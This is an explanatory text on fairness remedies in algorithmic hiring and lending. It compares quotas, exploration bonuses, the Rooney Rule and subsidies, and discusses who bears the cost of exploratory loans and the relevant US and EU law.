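Economists have compared similar remedies in hiring. A quota that makes an employer hire or promote equal shares of each group is a form of demographic parity. An exploration bonus raises a candidate's score when the employer knows little about similar people. Whether a quota can replace exploration depends partly on why the employer rates a group lower. The employer may have too few records of the group, as in the lending examples, or it may have plenty and be right that the group is less skilled, because people in the group expect to be turned down and so don't acquire the skills.

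### When employers' low expectations are accurate

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) modelled employers who promote workers to a demanding, better-paid job. The workers belong to two groups, B and W, with the same range of training costs. Employers see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker has trained. They set a stricter standard for a group they believe is less often qualified.

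If the better job is worth ω to a worker, training is worth

ω × [P(promotion | trained) − P(promotion | untrained)]

This value is small when the standard is so strict that almost nobody gets promoted, or so lenient that almost everybody does. Two identical groups can therefore end up in different stable situations. If employers expect few people in group B to be qualified, they set a strict standard for that group, so fewer of its members train, which confirms the employers' expectation.

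The following numbers fit an example in the paper. Trained workers pass the test 70% of the time, untrained workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. Training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the better job is worth 0.7, and an employer breaks even on promoting a worker who has a 60% chance of being qualified. Group W makes up 95% of the workforce.

Employers promote people in group W who get unclear results, so training is worth 0.56 and 56% of the group train. In group B they promote only those who pass, so training is worth 0.49 and 49% train. Among workers with unclear results, 66% are qualified in group W and 59% in group B, so employers are correct to promote these workers in group W and reject them in group B.

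If a quota requires equal promotion rates, employers lose less by promoting more of group B than by promoting fewer people from group W, because group B is small. They promote everyone in group B with an unclear result and some who failed. This makes training less valuable, so fewer people train, and employers have to promote more of those who fail, eventually about 21%.

| | Group W | Group B, no quota | Group B, quota |
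| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share promoted | 65% | 34% | 65% |
| Share trained | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| TPR | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Coate and Loury call this a "patronizing" equilibrium. The quota closes the gaps in promotion rates and TPRs, and employers now see how people in group B perform after every kind of test result. But the group is less qualified than before, and employers would return to a strict standard if the quota ended.

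A quota eliminates the stereotype if a stricter standard always reduces the share of a group that gets promoted, even after workers adjust their training. Equal promotion rates then require equal standards, which lead both groups to train at the same rate. Coate and Loury's rule of thumb is that promotion rates respond this way when the test is relatively uninformative, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the most favourable standard. Neither condition holds in the example.

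Exploration by one employer wouldn't help here either. An employer that promoted people in group B with unclear results would find that 59% of them were qualified and conclude that its old rule was right. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so one employer's experiment doesn't change how many of them train. If all employers did the same and workers expected it to continue, 56% of group B would train and the promotions would become profitable.

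Coate and Loury generally prefer paying disadvantaged workers a bonus when they get the better job. A large enough bonus raises training and eliminates the stereotype, and the government can then phase out the bonus. Paying employers to promote these workers can backfire in the same way as a quota. However, if employers promote nobody from a group, its members have no reason to train even for a large bonus, and a quota may be the only way to start.

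Laboratory tests give some support to quotas. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the outcome in which a quota removes the stereotype, but not the patronizing outcome, because participants invested in training more often than the theory predicts. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, paid firms to hire from the disadvantaged group. The payments almost eliminated discrimination while they lasted, but the effects could be short-lived.

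### When employers have too few records

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, studied a labour market in which workers' skills are fixed and the groups are identical, so the only problem is a lack of data. In each round, a firm hires one person from a new pool of candidates. All firms can see how past hires performed and use these records to estimate skill separately for each group.

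Without intervention, each firm hires the candidate with the highest estimated skill. If the first few minority hires happen to perform badly, later firms will underestimate the whole group. When each pool contains one candidate from each group, this error corrects itself, because the majority candidate sometimes looks weak and the firm then hires the minority candidate, which adds new data about the minority group. The total loss from hiring the wrong people then grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires.

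When the pool contains many majority candidates, at least one of them nearly always looks strong. Komiyama and Noda proved that if there are more than log₂(N) majority candidates for each minority candidate, where N is the number of hires, firms may never hire from the minority again after the initial sample. For 1,000 hires, the threshold is about ten. The probability that minority hiring stops in this way shrinks very slowly, if at all, as N grows, so the expected loss grows almost in proportion to N.

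Their remedy is a subsidy based on an upper confidence bound, the highest skill level that is still plausible given the data. If q̂ is a candidate's estimated skill and q̃ is the upper confidence bound, a firm that hires the candidate receives

subsidy = q̃ − q̂

Suppose a firm estimates a majority candidate's skill at 6.0 ± 0.2 and a minority candidate's at 5.5 ± 1.0. With a subsidy equal to the uncertainty, the candidates are worth 6.2 and 6.5 to the firm, so it hires the minority candidate. If further hires narrow the minority estimate to 5.5 ± 0.5, the minority candidate's value falls to 6.0 and firms go back to the majority candidate. If they raise the estimate to 6.3 ± 0.5, firms will prefer the minority candidate even without a subsidy.

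This subsidy limits the loss to about the square root of N for any mix of groups, but the government has to keep paying it. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose a hybrid rule that stops the subsidy for a candidate once the amount falls below a set multiple of the spread in predicted skill within that candidate's group. By then, some minority candidates will look good enough for firms to hire them without it. Total spending almost stops growing, and the loss still grows only with the square root of N. In simulations, the hybrid rule cost less than the permanent subsidy and led to slightly better hires.

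### The Rooney Rule

The Rooney Rule requires an employer to interview at least one candidate from each group, but the employer can hire anyone it interviews. Komiyama and Noda tested the rule in a version of their model where each firm interviews two candidates and learns something about their skill that wasn't in their files.

Suppose the firm estimates two majority candidates at 6.0 and 5.8, and a minority candidate at 5.0. Without the Rooney Rule, it interviews the two majority candidates. Under the rule, it interviews the stronger majority candidate and the minority candidate. If the interviews raise the majority candidate's estimate to 6.2 and the minority candidate's to 6.5, the firm hires the minority candidate and later sees how that person performs. But if an interview never changes an estimate by more than 0.4, the minority candidate can't be hired. The rule therefore produces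 useful data only when interviews are informative enough to reverse the firm's initial ranking.

With informative interviews, the Rooney Rule ends the underestimation of minority candidates without a subsidy or a hiring quota. This is one of the best theoretical results in support of using a constraint as exploration. But a permanent rule keeps causing losses, because when the majority has more candidates, its second-best candidate is often better than the best minority candidate, and the firm can't interview the top two majority candidates. In simulations with ten majority and two minority candidates per round, a permanent Rooney Rule caused larger losses than no rule. Ending it after 100 of the 1,000 rounds led to smaller losses and fairer hiring.

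These results assume that the groups are identical, which Komiyama and Noda acknowledge is unrealistic. The abstract of their 2024 journal version still recommends a temporary subsidy but doesn't mention the Rooney Rule.

### A test with real job applications

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used 88,666 applications for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science at a large US company. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about a tenth of those it interviewed. The researchers trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then used them to select which applicants to interview from January 2018 to April 2019.

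The first algorithm used ordinary supervised learning. It estimated each applicant's chance of being hired after an interview and picked those with the highest estimates. The second added an exploration bonus:

score = estimated chance of hire + 1.96 × √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the applicant's list of features, x̄ is the average list, and V measures how much past records vary in each feature and combination of features. The bonus is large for people with unusual features. If the only feature were a qualification held by 10% of the 2,617 people interviewed in the training period, the bonus would be about 11 percentage points for applicants who have it and 1 point for those who don't.

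The actual algorithm used many features, including education, work history, race and gender. Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average. But when a company interviews one applicant in 20, small differences in score can change many decisions.

The researchers call the share of interviewed people who get hired the "hiring yield". The table includes two variants: an exploring algorithm that isn't given race, ethnicity or gender, and a supervised algorithm with a quota that makes its choices match the mix of applicants.

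| Method | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Estimated hiring yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploration bonus | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exploration bonus, demographics hidden | 14% | Slightly below 27% |
| Supervised learning with a quota | About 19% | About 10% |

The bonus raised the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees without any demographic target, but it didn't equalise interview rates. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants, and the exploring algorithm would have interviewed them at about twice the rate of everyone else. An employer that wants equal rates would still need a constraint.

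### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The yields in the table are estimates, because the algorithms often picked people whom the recruiters had rejected. Li, Raymond and Bergman used inverse propensity weighting, as in the lending examples. Among the people an algorithm picked, a hire who had a one-in-20 chance of an interview counted as 20 hires. The yield was the weighted total of hires divided by the number of people picked. The method requires that everyone the algorithms picked had some chance of an interview, and they did, because the recruiters had in effect followed an exploring policy.

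The estimate also assumes that recruiters didn't use relevant information missing from the data. The researchers could test this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had useful information beyond the data, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews, but they didn't.

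The researchers then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring algorithm and 6.3% of those with low scores. Of the high scorers, 9.8% were Black or Hispanic, compared with 6.9% of the low scorers. Both differences are smaller than their standard errors if the estimates are independent, so this check provides only weak support for the exploring algorithm. There is much stronger evidence that supervised learning favours fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, who made up 4.5% of its high scorers and 13.9% of its low scorers.

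### Whether the quota got a fair test

Li, Raymond and Bergman attribute the quota's low yield to its timing. They applied it to each batch of 100 applicants, which left room for about one Black or Hispanic interviewee per batch. The algorithm couldn't interview three strong candidates from these groups in one batch and none in the next. The low yield may therefore reflect how the quota was applied rather than a general weakness of constraints compared with exploration.

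But the places reserved for Black and Hispanic applicants can't explain most of the drop. If none of those interviews had led to a hire, and the other 81% had led to hires at the supervised algorithm's usual rate, the overall yield would still have been 26%. For it to be 10%, the yield among White and Asian interviewees must also have fallen, to about 12% or less. The quota fixed the numbers of White and Asian interviewees too, and choosing within small batches may have ruled out many of the best candidates. Errors in the weighted estimates could also have contributed. A quota covering a whole year might have done much better. The researchers didn't test a quota combined with an exploration bonus.

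The study also provides little evidence that exploration improved later decisions. Neither algorithm visibly learned during the 16-month test, partly because they could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed, and their yields were almost the same by the end. In a simulation where Black applicants' chances of being hired rose steadily, the exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner than the supervised one. When the researchers made minority applicants' chances fall instead, the exploring algorithm selected far fewer of them, which a quota would have prevented.

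According to Li, Raymond and Bergman, a 2017 study by Miller found that minority representation stayed higher after temporary affirmative action policies ended. This evidence from actual hiring fits Komiyama and Noda's argument that a temporary policy can be enough, although the effect may also have lasted because workers acquired more skills.

### How hiring differs from lending

Employers risk less than lenders when they gather data on applicants. An interview takes staff time, but the company doesn't have to hire the person. A bank has to make a loan to learn whether the borrower will repay, and may wait years to find out. However, an interview shows only whether the company wants to hire someone, not how well they would do the job, so managers' prejudices can distort the outcomes that a hiring algorithm learns from. Li, Raymond and Bergman had performance ratings for only 180 hires, too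 few to train a model on job performance.

Employers also have a limited number of places. A bank can often make an extra trial loan without refusing another customer, but a company that interviews or hires one more person from a group it knows little about usually has to turn someone else away. Bonuses based on uncertainty suit this situation because they rank candidates against one another. A quota is harder to apply when applications arrive continuously, since the employer has to decide which applicants to count together.

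If AI interviews cost less than human ones, employers could afford to explore more by interviewing more of the people they now reject on paper. In a field experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports another field experiment, on recorded interviews and AI scoring. Neither experiment tested quotas or exploration bonuses, and no published live trial appears to compare them.

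## Who bears the cost of exploration

A failed exploratory loan can leave the borrower in debt and with a damaged credit record. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge this harm and reduce it by letting the classifier guide exploration, but they accept that some randomly selected applicants will still receive loans they can't repay.

### The objection to exploratory loans

The ethical objection to fair exploration has three premises:

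1. An exploratory loan can harm the borrower, and the lender's own model often predicts that it will.
2. The lender makes the loan partly to get information, which benefits the lender and later applicants more than this borrower.
3. Fair exploration draws more of these borrowers from a group that lenders have already treated badly.

If all three hold, the group that suffered from the gap in the lender's data also pays to fill it.

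The expected harm depends on repayment rates. Suppose a default hurts a borrower three times as much as a repaid loan helps. A loan then benefits the average borrower only if more than 75% of similar borrowers repay. The bank in the example estimates that group B's middle and low bands repay at 60% and 40%, so it would expect loans to harm both. At the true rates of 80% and 72%, the middle band gains and the low band loses slightly. The objection is therefore strongest when the model's estimates for rejected applicants are accurate, but the bank can't check those estimates without lending to some of these applicants.

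The second premise raises a question of consent. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* points out that research institutions must review experiments on people and their informed consent procedures, while companies don't have to meet the same standards when they run their own. Loan applicants have at least asked for the loan, but they may think approval means the bank expects them to repay. The bank could tell them when an approval is a trial.

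Rejection also does harm, because about 122 of the 160 people the bank rejects in group B would repay. In the earlier example, the bank explored by accepting one in eight of them, and 15 repaid while 5 defaulted. Without exploration, the bank would have refused all 20.

Later applicants from the same group may gain much more. Once the bank knows that group B's middle band repays at 80%, it can lend to all 80 people in the band every round, and 64 of them will repay. But this doesn't compensate the people who defaulted during the trial, and later applicants gain only if the model was wrong about their band. If the bank makes 20 trial loans in group A's low band, about 10 people default, and later applicants gain nothing because the bank was right to reject them.

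A cap on the false discovery rate limits how many exploratory loans the bank can make, but not the risk to any one borrower or each group's share of the defaults. Under the earlier budget of 34 exploratory loans, the bank could give all 34 to group B even if every one defaulted.

### The same objection applied to constraints

A fairness constraint can also make a lender accept people it expects to default. Under demographic parity, the bank lends to all 80 people in group B's middle band and expects 32 of them to default. Uniform exploration would give group B only 17 loans. The bank makes the 80 loans to equalise acceptance rates, which is no closer to acting for the borrower's benefit than lending to gather information. The loans go to the less-accepted group by design.

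In the example, only 16 of the 80 default, because the bank's estimate of the repayment rate was too low. If the estimate had been right, 32 people would default in every round for as long as the constraint applied. An exploring bank could stop once it saw the defaults. Anyone who rejects exploration because it exposes a disadvantaged group to bad loans should therefore object at least as strongly to this kind of constraint.

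The constraint also harms group A. The bank turns away 160 people from that group's middle band, 120 of whom would have repaid. A lender that meets the constraint only by accepting fewer people avoids risky new loans, but then all of the harm comes from refusals.

### When one group's presence changes another's costs

In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues raised social and ethical questions about AI systems that experiment on their users autonomously. They considered these questions urgent because the systems affect infrastructure that many people depend on, such as transportation. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018), Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues summarise the concern as some people or groups getting too much of the downside of exploration without enough of the upside.

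They then asked whether a minority can be worse off because an algorithm also serves a majority. In their example, a navigation service sends drivers over one of two bridges without knowing which is faster. The majority makes up 95% of drivers and can use only the top bridge. Most of the minority can use only the bottom bridge, but 5% of the minority can use either.

The service uses LinUCB, a standard algorithm that favours options it has little data about. When it serves everyone, it quickly gathers data about the top bridge from the majority, so it tends to send the drivers who have a choice over the bottom one. When it serves only the minority, it has more data about the bottom bridge and tends to send those drivers over the top one. The majority's presence therefore harms the minority if the top bridge is faster and helps it if the bottom bridge is.

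With T drivers, the minority's total loss grows at least as fast as √T in the bad case and stays below a constant in the good case. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always come close to the better of the two results, because the data don't distinguish the two cases well enough.

In the proof, the difference in quality between the bridges shrinks as 1/√T, which makes them hard to tell apart but also keeps the harm small. With a million drivers, about 2,500 have a choice of bridge, and sending all of them the wrong way would reduce their total reward by about 0.2%. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example somewhat pathological for a related reason. They find that one group's presence never harms another in the long run if the quality of each option stays fixed while the number of rounds grows.

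Raghavan and colleagues also show that the harm nearly disappears when the data are diverse enough. When they add a small random variation to the features of every option, an algorithm that always picks the option that currently looks best serves the minority almost as well as any algorithm could, whether or not that algorithm also has the majority's data. This is encouraging for services that always give the user something and observe the result, but less so for a bank, which learns nothing from rejecting an applicant.

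### Dividing the cost between groups

Baek and Farias study a different problem, in which groups share an option that is bad for all of them, but someone has to try it to find that out. A decision-maker tests the option on the group that loses least from each test, which is the group whose best alternative is worst, to minimise total regret, measured here in lost reward.

Suppose the shared option is worth 0.5 on average, while the best alternative is worth 0.6 for group A and 0.8 for group B. Each test of the shared option then loses group A 0.1 and group B 0.3 on average. Under the paper's assumptions about random variation, ruling out the shared option takes about 200 × log T tests for group A and 22 × log T for group B. The table gives each group's regret as a multiple of log T.

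| Arrangement | Group A's regret | Group B's regret | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each group learns alone | 20.0 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| Lowest total regret | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 18.9 | 3.3 | 22.2 |

In the arrangement with the lowest total regret, group A does all the testing and gains nothing from sharing data, while group B gets the information without testing. Theorem 1 proves more generally that if one group's best option is worse than every other group's, any policy that minimises total regret leaves that group no better off in the long run than if it had learned alone.

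The Nash bargaining solution instead maximises the product of the groups' gains from cooperating, so every group has to gain something. In the example, group B takes on about 6% of the tests, and total regret rises by 11%. Baek and Farias also tried this approach on dosing data for warfarin, a blood thinner, with patients grouped by race and by age. It balanced the gains between groups with a small increase in total regret.

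Their result gives a lender a reason to check which groups it tests, because a bank that explores wherever it expects to lose least may keep testing the same one. But the model assumes that the decision-maker and the groups want the same thing. This is only partly true in lending, because a loan that the borrower repays with difficulty can still be profitable for the bank.

The burden of exploration can also fall unevenly between lenders. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) compares a learner that explores for itself with a free rider that watches it. A lone learner's regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it roughly doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000, while the free rider's regret stays below a constant. If the other learner does well enough over time, the free rider only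 needs to see how often that learner chose each option, not the rewards it received.

Free riding is harder when the best choice depends on a person's features. Jung and colleagues prove that the free rider then needs to know both the features and the results of the people it observes. In lending, a rival could see the results of a bank's exploration in shared credit records, but might lack the bank's application data. If rivals can easily learn from a bank's exploration, each bank has a reason to wait for another to explore, which supports the case for a public subsidy like the one Komiyama and Noda proposed for hiring.

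### Equal exploration and equal harm

Giving groups equal amounts of exploration doesn't give them equal amounts of harm. *Signed Exposure* analyses this difference for platforms where AI agents contact people on a user's behalf, which some recipients welcome and others don't. A group's burden is

burden = share of the group contacted × share of those contacts that are unwelcome

The paper uses survey data from 2,499 users of a dating platform, where women were on average less willing than men to deal with another person's agent. If the platform contacts 10% of users and picks men and women at equal rates, women get 1.7 times as many unwelcome contacts per person as men. To equalise unwelcome contacts, it has to contact women at 70% of the rate for men. The paper proves that a platform generally cannot equalise both contact rates and unwelcome contacts per person when the most willing members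 of each group differ in average willingness.

A platform that doesn't know who is willing has to learn by contacting people, and this exploration burdens them. In simulations of 250 rounds, an algorithm that estimated the equal-burden rule as it learned kept women's total burden within about 3% of men's. Its regret was 2.3% higher than that of an algorithm with no fairness rule. An algorithm that equalised contact rates ended with a burden ratio of 1.47.

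The bank faces a similar choice when it divides its 34 exploratory loans. Applicants it would otherwise reject repay at a rate of 50% in group A and 76% in group B. The table shows the expected results per 1,000 applicants from each group.

| Way of dividing the loans | Trial loans (A, B) | Defaults per 1,000 (A, B) | Repaid loans per 1,000 (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal rates among all applicants | 27, 7 | 17, 8 | 17, 27 |
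| Roughly equal defaults | 22, 12 | 14, 14 | 14, 46 |
| Uniform among rejected people | 17, 17 | 11, 20 | 11, 65 |
| Inverse to group's share of applicants | 7, 27 | 4, 32 | 4, 103 |

The rule that explores group B most gives it by far the most defaults, as the objection predicts, but also the most repaid loans. If a default hurts three times as much as a repaid loan helps, the trial loans benefit group B slightly on average and harm group A. A lender that equalised defaults would withhold loans from the group more likely to benefit from them. It would also have to estimate the default rates as it explored, because it doesn't know them beforehand.

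*Signed Exposure* also identifies a hidden harm from noisy scores, which matters for fairness constraints as well. When scores for one group become less accurate, more of its members can clear a high cutoff by chance, and those who do are less suitable. In a simulation based on the survey, doubling the measurement error for women raised their contact rate from 62% to 90% of men's and their burden from 0.73 to 1.61 times men's. A lender with poor data about a group could similarly report a smaller gap in acceptance rates while choosing the wrong people from that group.

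### Small loans and short contracts

A lender can reduce the harm of each default by exploring with smaller loans. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* studies this option, along with internships and short contracts in hiring. The difficulty is that someone who repays a small loan might still default on a large one. Let γ be the probability that an unqualified person completes the small commitment, so that the lender wrongly records them as qualified. If p is the true share of qualified people, the share who appear qualified is

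p + γ × (1 − p)

If γ is 50%, a group in which 65% of people are qualified will appear to be 82.5% qualified. A bank that believed this figure would offer full-size loans that are unprofitable. If the bank knew γ, it could correct the figure, but the correction would also make random errors larger.

The paper compares small-scale and full-size exploration over two stages. The lender explores in stage one, then uses what it has learned to set a cutoff for stage two. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the second cutoff is, on average, at least as close to the best one after full-size exploration as after small-scale exploration (Theorem 4).

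Theorem 5 gives a condition under which small-scale exploration nevertheless costs no more in total:

(1 − N₂/N₁) × (L × α₀ − M × α₁) ≥ l × (1 − γ) × α₀

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two stages, and α₀ and α₁ are the shares of unqualified and qualified people. L is the loss from a default on a full loan, l is the loss from a default on a small one, and M is the cost of rejecting a qualified person.

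Suppose 1,000 people apply in stage one and 500 in stage two, half of them are qualified, L is 0.7, M is 0.3, l is 0.07 and γ is 50%. The left side is 0.10 and the right side is about 0.02, so the small loans cost less overall. But if both stages have the same number of applicants, the left side is zero, and the condition holds only if small loans never cause a loss. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an ordinary lender with a steady flow of applicants. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and total costs were still lower with the small commitments in simulations on Adult and FICO data with 500 people in each stage.

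Under the paper's definition, a high γ means that the small commitment identifies unqualified people poorly, although the paper describes it as a sign of accuracy. A high γ makes the condition easier to meet because fewer people default on the small loan. If γ is 1, nobody defaults and the lender learns nothing about who is qualified.

Small loans are a good way to limit harm to borrowers if a small default damages a person's credit record much less than a large one does. However, qualified applicants receive less than they applied for. If γ differs between groups, the repayment records will also overstate one group's repayment rate more than the other's.

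### Using group membership in the decision

Under fair exploration, a lender considers an applicant's group when deciding whether to make a loan. A lender using a fairness constraint may use group membership only in training, as in Agarwal and colleagues' method, though some such lenders also apply different rules to each group.

This difference matters under US law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs, because of race or sex. A rule that raises someone's chance of a trial loan because of their race is hard to reconcile with the credit law, and a race-based bonus in a hiring score could likewise conflict with the employment law. A constraint applied only in training is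 easier to defend, but it isn't automatically lawful, since the lender still chooses the model partly for its effect on each group.

The credit law makes an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which can direct loans to people with particular social needs. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed barring for-profit lenders from using race, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes. Therefore, a lender can't assume that the exception covers fair exploration.

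The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies most credit scoring and recruitment systems as high-risk. It allows their providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That provision suits a fairness constraint used in training or testing, but it doesn't by itself permit a lender to decide individual applications by ethnic group. EU equality law allows some positive action, but the Court of Justice ruled in *Kalanke* (1995) against giving women automatic priority over equally qualified men.

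A lender can explore without using group membership, for example by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject. But a ban on using group membership also limits how the lender can use the results. The bank in the example estimates repayment separately for each group, which already breaks such a ban. If it combined the groups, it would estimate that 71% of the middle band repays and accept everyone in it, including group B's 80 members, without any exploration.

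The low band would be a harder case. Exploration would show that 57% of its members repay overall, too few for lending to be profitable, so the bank would continue to reject all of them, including about 58 people in group B who would have repaid. To lend to those people, the bank would need to find another lawful feature that distinguishes them from the people who would default.
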